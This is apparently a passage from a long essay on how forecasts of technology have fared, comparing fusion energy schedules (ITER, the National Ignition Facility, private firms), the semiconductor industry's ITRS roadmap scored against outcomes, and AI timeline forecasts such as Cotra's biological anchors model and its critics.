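Congress adopted a similar goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around 2000. These dates were targets, and Congress never provided the rising budgets envisaged in the Act. The United States built neither machine. In 1990 an official advisory committee proposed 2025 for the demonstration plant, a date that has also passed. The expected wait had grown from 22 years to 35 over fourteen years.

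ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members, including the European Union, the United States, China and Russia, signed the construction agreement in 2006. They aim to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. A demonstration power plant would follow.

| Schedule adopted | Start of operation | Start of deuterium–tritium operation |
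|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

Over eighteen years, ITER's planned start of operation moved back by eighteen years, and each revision put it nine or ten years away. Under the latest schedule, operation starts with a more complete machine, so full performance has been delayed somewhat less. Deuterium–tritium operation slipped by twelve years between 2010 and 2024.

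Factories delivered major ITER components late, engineers found defects in the vacuum vessel and cracks in cooling pipes, and the pandemic interrupted work. A shortage of money does not explain most of the delay, because ITER's members kept paying as costs rose. Taking an outside view would have given forecasters reason to doubt each new date, but not a better date. If a project slips by a year every year, extrapolating the slippage gives no finishing date.

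### The triple product trend

Fusion researchers often say that the triple product doubled about every 1.8 years until the late 1990s, slightly faster than Moore's law for computer chips. We can check this against the dated table in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). The table lists the triple product in particles per cubic metre times seconds times kiloelectronvolts, where one kiloelectronvolt is a temperature of about 11.6 million degrees.

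The Soviet T-3 tokamak reached 2.0 × 10^16 in 1969, and TFTR reached 7.9 × 10^20 in February 1995. That is a 40,000-fold increase, or 15.3 doublings in about 26 years. The average doubling time of 1.7 years is close to the popular figure, but the growth rate changed greatly over the period.

| Period | Record machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | T-3 to Alcator A | 11 months |
| 1978–1995 | Alcator A to TFTR | 3.3 years |
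| Since 1995 | No new tokamak record | – |

The 1976 plan is best compared with a trend forecast made in the same year. Princeton's newest tokamak reached a triple product of 3.2 × 10^18 in 1976, which meant the triple product had doubled about every year since 1969. ITER's projected peak is 7.4 × 10^21, or 11.2 doublings above the 1976 value. Extrapolating the trend would have put that peak in about 1987, four years before the plan's experimental power reactor was due on path III. On ITER's current schedule, the trend forecast was about half a century too early.

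A later starting point gives a better forecast, though still a poor one. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Its gain of about 0.67 is still the record for a tokamak. Wurzel and Hsu's figures give that experiment a triple product of 4.7 × 10^20, so ITER's projected peak is 16 times higher:

waiting time = 1.8 years × log2(7.4 × 10^21 / 4.7 × 10^20) = 7.2 years

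The trend line reaches ITER-level performance around the start of 2005. Using the slower rate since 1978 moves the date to about 2011. As of late 2026, no machine has reached that level, so the two forecasts are at least 21 and 15 years too early.

Progress in the triple product stopped partly because raising it further required a much larger machine. ITER should have three times the density of JET's record plasma and seven times the confinement time, at a somewhat lower temperature. Heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma, and with the magnets available in the 1990s, the practical way to gain so much confinement was to build a tokamak with about ten times JET's plasma volume.

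Earlier progress had come in smaller steps. Eight tokamaks in the Soviet Union, the United States, France and Britain set successive records between 1969 and 1995, and a single country could afford most of them. The next step needed one very large machine, which governments did not agree to build until 2006 and are still building. Fusion experiments also have no product to sell, whereas chip makers could use the sales of one generation to help pay for the next.

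In its last years, JET ran longer pulses to prepare for ITER rather than trying to extend the record. It released 59 megajoules in one experiment in 2021 and 69 in another in 2023. Both were records for fusion energy released, but the gains were only 0.33 and 0.37.

A forecaster in 1997 could have foreseen the halt by asking which machine would produce the next data point. ITER's design already existed, but its cost was causing political trouble, and no other planned machine of that size had funding. Component analysis would have been more useful for identifying this bottleneck than for predicting when it would end.

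### Laser fusion and the National Ignition Campaign

Governments did fund the roadmap for laser fusion, but its early estimates of the laser energy required were far too low. In 1972 a group led by John Nuckolls at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that a pulse of about one kilojoule might be enough for breakeven. Breakeven eventually took about 2,000 kilojoules.

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, completed in 2009, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, heating its inner wall so that it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule about two millimetres wide, which drives the rest inwards at hundreds of kilometres per second. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, fusion starts there and spreads through the surrounding fuel.

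The National Ignition Campaign began in 2006 and planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Its designers simulated the whole implosion on supercomputers and used the results to set specifications for the laser pulse, the capsule's smoothness, the implosion's speed and symmetry, and how much capsule material could mix into the fuel. These measurable requirements made the plan a roadmap forecast in a strict sense. If every part met its specification, the simulations predicted ignition with energy to spare. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had warned in 2005 that the first attempts, then planned for 2010, were unlikely to succeed.

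The campaign ended without ignition. Its best experiments released only a few kilojoules, and the pressure at the centre was two to three times too low. The laser worked, but several assumptions about the implosion did not hold:

- The capsules were less stable than the simulations predicted. Small flaws grew during the implosion and mixed capsule material into the hot fuel, which cooled it. The thin membrane that held the capsule in place caused some of the damage.
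- The X-rays pushed unevenly, so the fuel did not form a compact sphere and much of the implosion's energy went to waste.
- Plasma inside the metal cylinder scattered some of the laser light and transferred energy between beams, so the capsule received a weaker and less predictable push.

Researchers closed the gap over the next decade by repeatedly changing the design. In 2013 they made the first part of the laser pulse stronger, which made the implosion more stable but reduced compression somewhat. They later switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones and put less gas in the cylinder, which reduced the scattering. They also used larger capsules with fewer defects and narrowed the tube that fills them with fuel.

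In August 2021 an experiment released about 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Wurzel and Hsu count this as the point when the centre ignited and the burn began to spread, although the gain was about 0.7. The team then thickened the capsule and raised the laser energy by about 8%. On 5 December 2022 the facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. This met the official definition of ignition, which requires more fusion energy than laser energy, ten years and two months late.

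A trend forecast made in January 2018 would have been less than two years late. The best experiment released about 2 kilojoules in 2012 and about 56 kilojoules by January 2018, and extending that growth to 2,000 kilojoules gives a date in 2024. The same calculation in mid-2020, after more than two years with little improvement, would have given about 2029. Progress then became much faster, because helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the surrounding fuel and cause more reactions. In 2021 the record rose eightfold in six months. Extrapolating the energy released will tend to be too pessimistic just below the threshold for this self-heating, provided researchers can reach it.

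The roadmap method had also improved by 2022. Before the December shot, Livermore researchers estimated a more than 70% chance of ignition by combining their simulations with data from earlier experiments, which showed how real implosions differed from the design. Their original simulations had lacked this data.

The facility is still far from being a power plant. By May 2025 it had exceeded a gain of 1 in eight experiments, with a best result of 4.13. That experiment released about 8.6 megajoules, less than 3% of the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity the laser draws for each shot, and converting the heat to electricity would lose some of that energy. A power plant would also need to fire several times a second, while the facility fires a few times a day at most.

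### Private timetables in late 2026

Private companies have set much earlier dates than the government programmes. Some of those dates have already passed.

| Milestone | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC: scientific gain above 1 | 2025 | Expected in 2027 |
| Helion's Polaris: net electricity | 2024 | Not achieved; company now aims only to show electricity from fusion |
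| Helion's Orion: commercial electricity | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by MIT researchers, is building the SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts. Its magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which can produce stronger fields than ITER's magnets and so hold a similar plasma in a much smaller machine. According to Wurzel and Hsu's table, SPARC's projected triple product is 6.2 × 10^21, more than 80% of ITER's, in about a fortieth of the plasma volume. If SPARC achieves this in 2027, it will reach roughly ITER-level performance twelve years before ITER does. Even then, the triple product will have doubled only three times in the 32 years since TFTR's record.

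Funding has not been SPARC's main problem. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) puts its total funding at $4 billion. In August, the chief executive described SPARC as about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Shankland wrote on the company's blog that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", first with a basic plasma and then with increasingly powerful pulses (2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*).

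Shankland argues that the company dealt with the likely bottleneck first. Outside physicists had doubted the magnets more than the plasma, so engineers tested a large prototype in 2021 and have since tested 13 of the production magnets. SPARC's designers also aim for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that target and still reach 1. The National Ignition Campaign's simulations also showed a comfortable margin, but SPARC's deserves more trust because its designers have decades of measurements from similar tokamaks, though none of those machines has had a plasma that mostly heats itself. A gain above 1 would show that the plasma works. The company plans a separate power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s, which will face the tritium and materials problems that SPARC mostly avoids.

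Helion, in Washington state, has promised fusion electricity by an earlier date than almost any other company. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets, and are designed to recover electricity directly as the plasma pushes back. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company first expected its Polaris prototype to show net electricity as soon as 2024. Helion has since dropped the word "net", which it called poorly defined. The change matters because a machine can convert some fusion energy into electricity while using far more electricity than it produces.

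Helion has also weakened its forecast for Orion, the plant meant to supply Microsoft. The company had said that supply would begin in 2028, and in December 2025 it still promised on its website at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up. One of its executives has now ruled out full operation at 50 megawatts in 2028. The contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, but Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying electricity. Helion missed its original forecast for Polaris, but the 2028 date for Orion is still unresolved.

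Two physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design requires the fuel nuclei in a power plant to stay much hotter than the surrounding electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably could not. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool.

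Published results from similar plasmas give little support to Helion's dates. The highest triple product Wurzel and Hsu list for this type of plasma is 2.3 × 10^17, from Helion's rival TAE Technologies in 2021. TFTR's record is more than 3,000 times higher. Helion's plasmas may do much better than TAE's because they are compressed, but Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

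## Computer chips: a roadmap built on a trend

Chip makers took their dates from Moore's law and used a roadmap to work out what engineers had to achieve by each date, whereas fusion planners listed the machines they needed and then estimated when each would run.

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches called transistors. The voltage on one part of a transistor, the gate, turns the current on or off. Manufacturers make hundreds of chips at once on a silicon wafer. In lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch that pattern into the material beneath. Finer patterns fit more transistors on each wafer, and for decades they also made transistors cheaper and faster.

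The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined it to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The last ITRS edition came out in 2016, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced the series. The 2001 edition is good to score because its fifteen-year tables end in 2016. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts contributed.

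### From dates to a work list

A central committee first set each year's half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a memory chip. The half-pitch was 130 nanometres in 2001 and would shrink by about 30% every three years, to 22 nanometres in 2016. Each three-year step would roughly halve the area a transistor needs, so five steps would multiply the density by about 32.

Working groups then calculated what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve. For example, a processor's gates could vary in length by only 10%, and lithography could cause two-thirds of the variance. The lithographers' allowance was therefore:

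2001: 65 nm × 10% × √(2/3) = 5.3 nm

2016: 9 nm × 10% × √(2/3) = 0.7 nm

The 2016 figure is about the width of three silicon atoms. Nobody in 2001 knew how to control a production line that tightly.

The groups coloured such requirements red to show that no one knew of a solution that could be manufactured. Red cells started within about five years in most tables, and people in the industry called them the "red brick wall". The compilers expected that engineers would meet some red requirements, perhaps late, and would never meet others. They warned readers not to treat every number as a certainty.

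The central committee also used its targets to push back against working groups that became too cautious. *Issues in the Future of Computing* (DeBenedictis, 2008) describes the spreadsheet behind the transistor forecasts. Some rows were defined as exponentials. Experts filled in others from a schedule of inventions that had to reach production in particular years, then adjusted values by hand until the curve looked smooth. The component figures were not an independent check on the trend, because the experts had chosen them to fit it.

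### Scoring the 2001 edition

| Item | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, memory | 22 nm in 2016 | About 18 nm |
| Half-pitch, processors | 22 nm in 2016 | 26 nm (Intel) |
| Transistors per square centimetre, processors | 2.2–2.9 billion in 2016 | 1.6–2.6 billion |
| Gate length | 9 nm in 2016 | About 20 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.4 V in 2016 | 0.7–0.8 V, higher at top speed |
| Clock speed | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | 4–5 GHz |
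| Successor to optical lithography | Needed by 2010 | Extreme ultraviolet, 2018–19 |
| 450 mm wafers | High volume around 2013 | Never adopted |

The density forecast was good. The lower outcome is for a large Intel server processor, with 7.2 billion transistors on 4.56 square centimetres, and the higher is for Apple's A10 phone chip. A graphics chip that Nvidia announced in 2016 falls between them, at 2.5 billion transistors per square centimetre, based on figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*. The Intel chip is the closest in type to the high-performance processors in the forecast. Compared with it, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8, which is less than three years of progress at the planned rate.

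The compilers did well partly because they used the slower long-run rate rather than the recent, faster one. Between 1995 and 2001, each 30% shrink had taken the industry two years instead of three. Extending that pace would have given 12 to 16 billion transistors per square centimetre in 2016, roughly five to ten times too many. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) explains that the compilers returned to the slower rate because the next generations of lithography were still immature. Farmer and Lafond likewise found that longer records give better forecasts.

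Costs also came out close to plan, as far as outsiders can tell. In the 2001 tables, the cost of memory falls to 0.042 millionths of a cent per bit in 2016, or about $3.60 per gigabyte. Memory sold for roughly $3 to $4 per gigabyte that year. The processor forecast was just under 0.6 millionths of a cent per transistor. Teardown analysts estimated that Apple paid about $27 for each A10, or 0.8 millionths of a cent per transistor, including the manufacturer's profit.

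Wafers 450 millimetres across would have had 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers that factories began using around 2001. The roadmap's compilers doubted that anyone could grow such large silicon crystals cheaply. Chip makers and equipment suppliers set up a joint programme, but neither side wanted to pay to redesign every machine in the factory, and they abandoned the programme in the mid-2010s. Factories in 2026 still use 300-millimetre wafers.

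### Why clock speed stalled

A processor's clock sets how many basic steps it takes each second. The roadmap forecast 4.0 GHz for 2004, close to the 3.8 GHz that Intel's fastest desktop processor reached that year. Clock speeds then almost stopped rising. In 2024 Intel released a desktop processor that peaked at 6.2 GHz, still below the 6.7 GHz forecast for 2007.

The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. When engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power consumption is proportional to

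capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance, the charge the transistor stores per volt, also falls by 30%. Power per transistor is therefore multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about a half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

If the voltage stays fixed, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about one, so each transistor uses as much power as before. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square centimetre doubles in one generation.

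Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to be well above it. Even when the transistor is off, heat lets a few electrons through. Lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt lets through roughly ten times as many, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce this effect. By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the threshold much further without wasting too much power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

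Engineers had known about the problem for decades. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the roadmap's record, points out that Dennard warned in his 1974 paper that this leakage would not scale. The 2001 roadmap includes a calculation that high-performance processors would exceed their power limits 25-fold within fifteen years. Its compilers treated this as a problem for chip designers to solve and left the clock forecast at 28.8 GHz.

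They had already lowered that forecast for another reason. Until 2000, the roadmap's model had clock speed doubling with each generation. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from faster transistors, and the rest from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. The 2001 compilers recognised that designers could not keep shortening the steps. Continued doubling every three years would have given a forecast of 54 GHz for 2016. By analysing the two sources of speed separately, the compilers removed part of the error, but they missed the more important limit.

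The compilers did not add power to the listed limits on clock speed until 2007, when they also cut the expected growth from about 17% a year to 8%. At the new rate, their 2007 figure of 4.7 GHz would still reach 9.4 GHz in 2016, about twice the actual speed. The review's author asked people in the industry whether the earlier numbers had been failed predictions or just ambitious targets. Dennard declined to judge, but replied, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

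Other forecasters made the same mistake. Intel (2001) expected processors to exceed 10 GHz in 2005 or 2006, nearly twice the roadmap's figure. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chart of rising clock speeds, but according to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the points for 2001 to 2016 were ITRS projections rather than a record of past progress.

One independent analysis of chip components did predict a slowdown. DeBenedictis describes a 2000 study in which University of Texas researchers modelled how far a signal could travel along a chip's wires in one clock cycle. They concluded that processor performance would grow by only 12% a year. By 2008, DeBenedictis put recent growth at about 30%. Manufacturers had begun putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which used the extra transistors without requiring a faster clock.

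### Predictions that Moore's law would end

At the end of the 1990s, many specialists expected miniaturisation to run into trouble within a few years. Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, reported a wall of red cells for conventional chips beyond the 100-nanometre generation, which was due in 2005. The 2001 edition brought the wall forward to as early as 2003. An article in Semiconductor Digest noted that earlier editions had also contained red cells. Manufacturers passed 100 nanometres on schedule, and by the end of 2007 they were selling chips made with what they called a 45-nanometre process.

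Several of the limits were real but applied only to a particular design or material. One was how thin the insulating layer beneath the gate could be. By 2001 the layer was less than two nanometres thick, and electrons were beginning to tunnel through it. The compilers expected that some chips would need a new insulator by about 2005. In 2007 Intel introduced one based on hafnium, which could be thicker and still do the same electrical job. The online review concludes that the problem was easy to foresee, but that finding a material that worked took years of experiments with unpredictable results.

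Gate length also reached a practical limit. Below about 20 nanometres, a gate lying on top of a flat transistor no longer shuts off the current well. Chip makers therefore raised the channel into a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides. The 2001 roadmap said such designs might enter production by about 2007, and Intel began selling them in 2012. Gates became only slightly shorter after that, but engineers kept raising density by packing transistors closer together.

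The limit on lithography comes from the wavelength of light. For a single exposure,

smallest half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best tools in development used light of 193 nanometres, and a lens working in air has a practical maximum aperture of about 0.93. That gives 52 nanometres, so the 2001 compilers had good reason to think that 45 nanometres would require something else. They planned to use 157-nanometre light first, and then a new technology such as extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) or electron beams.

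Lithographers got past this limit without changing the light source. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 36 nanometres. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) already lists this technique, immersion lithography, as a candidate for 45 nanometres. According to Nanowerk (2014), immersion put an end to 157-nanometre lithography. Manufacturers later printed one set of lines and then another in the gaps, which made the finished pattern finer than the formula allowed for a single exposure.

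EUV uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which air and most materials absorb, so the machine needs a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. Intel expected production tools by 2005. Making a bright enough light source proved hardest. Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, brought EUV into production in 2018 and 2019, and Intel's first EUV processors went on sale in December 2023. The 2001 roadmap listed EUV as one of several candidates, so its clearest error was the claim that optical lithography could not go beyond 2010.

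Levinson (2003), a lithography specialist, told an audience that the industry must either work very close to the limits of its optics or adopt a radically new approach. The industry worked close to those limits for about fifteen years, then adopted a radically new approach.

Density could increase through a new material, a new transistor shape or a new way of printing, so a limit on one route did not stop it. Clock speed had fewer alternatives because the leakage affects any transistor that works in the usual way. According to slides from the National Research Council (2011), a replacement was already mature when the older bipolar transistor reached its own power limit, but no new device was comparably ready in 2011.

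### What a "node" measures

Chip makers call each manufacturing generation a node and name it after a length, which in the 2001 roadmap was the half-pitch of a memory chip. Even then, that length was a poor guide to processors, whose gates were only 65 nanometres long in the 130-nanometre generation.

The names later stopped matching any particular dimension. Intel's "14-nanometre" process, its most advanced in 2016, had a smallest half-pitch of 26 nanometres and gates of about 20 nanometres. In TSMC's "3-nanometre" process, the most closely spaced wires are more than 20 nanometres apart.

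The choice of measure can change whether a forecast looks too cautious or too optimistic. The 2001 roadmap predicted the 22-nanometre node for 2016. Intel's process was more than a full generation ahead of that forecast by name, but slightly behind it by half-pitch. Transistors per square centimetre is a better measure, although it varies with the type of chip because memory cells pack more tightly than logic.

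The expected rate changed as well. The 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 1.5 to 2 years, but in its tables the number of transistors on a processor doubled only every three years. Whether Moore's law still held in 2016 therefore depends on the definition used.

### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

A new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, masks, coatings and measuring tools at about the same time. A supplier that develops a coating for a machine nobody buys loses its investment. The roadmap gave suppliers a common date. Lithography equipment had to be ready a year before chip production, with a development version ready two or three years before production. The compilers also wanted companies and governments to agree on fewer lithography options, because the industry could not afford to develop them all fully. A shared forecast could therefore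 plausibly have made progress faster and more regular.

There are two arguments against the forecast being self-fulfilling. First, Moore published his observation in 1965, and the trend was well established before the first national roadmap in 1992. Second, chip makers moved faster than the published schedule. The 1994 edition planned a 30% shrink every three years, but companies achieved one every two. The 2001 compilers explained that firms often treated the roadmap's figures as targets to beat in order to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. Publishing a schedule may therefore have intensified competition.

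The best evidence comes from comparing forecasts within the same edition of the roadmap, where the same experts published the industry's coordinated plans for density, clock speed, voltage and larger wafers. Density came close to plan, clock speed and voltage did not, and the industry never adopted the larger wafers. Coordination can help suppliers deliver what is physically possible and worth paying for, but it could not stop transistors from leaking current or get equipment makers to fund tools for 450-millimetre wafers.

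Nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without the roadmap, because no comparable chip industry developed without one. By the end of 2018, only three companies still made the most advanced chips, and they could do much of their planning directly with a few suppliers.

### Density and cost since 2016

Density kept rising after the ITRS ended. Apple's A10 had 26 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016, and its A17 Pro had about 183 million in 2023, a doubling every two and a half years. Extending the 2001 roadmap's line to 2023, with density doubling every three years, gives 111 to 144 million, which is somewhat too low for the densest phone chips.

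The latest step is much smaller. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, increases the density of a typical chip by about 15% over its 3-nanometre process. Memory cells on processors have almost stopped shrinking, so a chip with a lot of memory gains less density from a new process than its logic circuits do.

Cost per transistor has departed further from the trend. The 2001 roadmap projected that it would fall by 29% a year. One set of estimates from 2020 put the price of a processed wafer at about $4,000 for TSMC's 16-nanometre process and $17,000 for its 5-nanometre process. Apple's phone chips became about five times denser between the two, so the cost per transistor fell by only about a sixth.

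The price per transistor appears to have risen with the newest process. According to press reports, a wafer costs about $20,000 with the 3-nanometre process and $30,000 with the 2-nanometre one. Paying 50% more for 15% more transistors makes each one about 30% more expensive, before counting defective chips. These are TSMC's prices, not its production costs, and the company has few rivals and earns large margins, as Illumina did in genome sequencing. Wafer prices have usually fallen as a process matures, so transistors may still become cheaper over time. But as of 2026, moving to the newest process no longer reliably makes them cheaper.

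## AI forecasts built from requirements

Forecasters have used the falling price of computing to predict dates for AI as well as for chips. They estimate how much computation a human-level machine needs, then work out when someone will be able to afford it. Others list the abilities that AI systems lack and argue that human-level AI is far off until researchers supply them. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, starts by predicting when AI will master a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which it puts in the near future, then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap.

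### Matching the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a machine would need to do the work of the retina, and scaled that up to the whole brain. He arrived at about 10^13 operations per second and projected human-level AI for around 2010. He was right about the hardware, as the 2008 supercomputer Roadrunner was a hundred times faster than his estimate required.

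But Moravec had counted the operations needed to run a mind, and training a modern AI system takes far more. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. A machine as fast as the one Moravec had in mind would have needed about 950 years to perform them.

In 2005 Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, about 10^16 operations per second. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. Kurzweil's bet requires much longer interviews, so it is unresolved. The reverse-engineering proved unnecessary, since engineers built GPT-4.5 without a map of any brain.

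### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Like Sandberg's model of brain emulation, hers was a combined forecast, and it took its requirement from biology. *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she released in 2020, warned that many of its numbers were still in flux.

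She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and allowed for a machine needing ten times as many. She then used several comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train such a machine with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Feedback every few seconds or minutes | 20% |
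| Neural network, medium | Feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |

The weights on the anchors add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

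The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They multiply the operations the model performs per second by the seconds it must run before it learns whether it did well, and then by the number of such lessons. With an average of 32 seconds between lessons and 22 trillion lessons, the short version comes to

10^16 × 32 × (2.2 × 10^13) = 7 × 10^30 operations

If feedback takes a thousand times longer to reach the model, the requirement rises a thousandfold. The evolution anchor is even higher, at more than 10^40 operations.

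Cotra extended three trends to turn requirements into dates. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every 2.5 years. A dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, and that number would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and keep growing until it equaled around 1% of US economic output.

A simplified example shows how the trends combine. Suppose a model needs 10^33 operations with 2020 algorithms, and a company will pay $100 billion to train it. Each dollar then has to buy the equivalent of 10^22 operations, which is 100,000 times the 2020 figure, or 16.6 doublings. Hardware and algorithms each double what a dollar achieves every 2.5 years, so together they double it every 1.25 years:

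waiting time = 1.25 years × 16.6 = 21 years

Counting from the start of 2020, the company could afford the model in late 2040.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the full model's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are the dates by which someone could afford to train it, and building it would take longer.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had found that her 2020 figure for computing per dollar was nearly ten times too low. She had also lowered the requirement. In 2020 she thought a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which might require long and costly training. By 2022 she thought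 a system that could automate most AI research would be enough, and that it could do this without learning so efficiently.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.) He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In his view, the amount needed depends on how much the designers understand, which nobody can know until they are close to succeeding. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete, much as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900.

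Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, conceded most of the model's specific weaknesses but defended it, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, as a way to set limits on the date. He argued that if known methods would work at some enormous cost, a better idea can only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky could accept much of that and still object to planning around 2050.

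An episode from 2022 supports Yudkowsky's point about the requirement. Researchers at DeepMind found that language models of a given size had been trained on too little data, and that smaller models trained on more data performed better with the same amount of computation. Cotra counted this improvement as a reason for later dates, because she had based the model's size on the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* replied that a much smaller model might reach human level, since brains face limits on data that machines do not. If so, Cotra should not have based the model's size on the brain.

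The effect on the date depends on how fast the trends are moving. The table repeats the $100 billion example with a requirement a thousand times higher and three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress | 10^33 operations | 10^36 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 2040 | 2053 |
| Doubling every 16 months (image classifiers, 2012–19) | 2034 | 2043 |
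| Tripling every year (recent AI models) | 2028 | 2033 |

A thousandfold error in the requirement, which Cotra took from biology, moves the forecast date by more than 12 years at Cotra's rate and by 5 years at the fastest rate. Changing the algorithmic trend alone moves the date by 12 to 20 years, so that trend was a larger risk to the forecast than the requirement.

### What went wrong with the inputs

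Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That rate is the 16-month doubling time in the table. She lengthened the doubling time to 2.5 years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on something as broad as transformative AI.

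Ajeya Cotra's adjustment to the rate of algorithmic progress went in the wrong direction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares her inputs with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. She had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they had become three times as efficient each year since 2020. Researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on the easy task of matching an old image classifier's performance, while frontier models had much more room to improve. Her forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close. Overall, she expected the effective computation behind the largest models to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

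Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and based the algorithmic forecast on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. If it had used ranges instead, testing which inputs mattered most would probably have exposed the problem.

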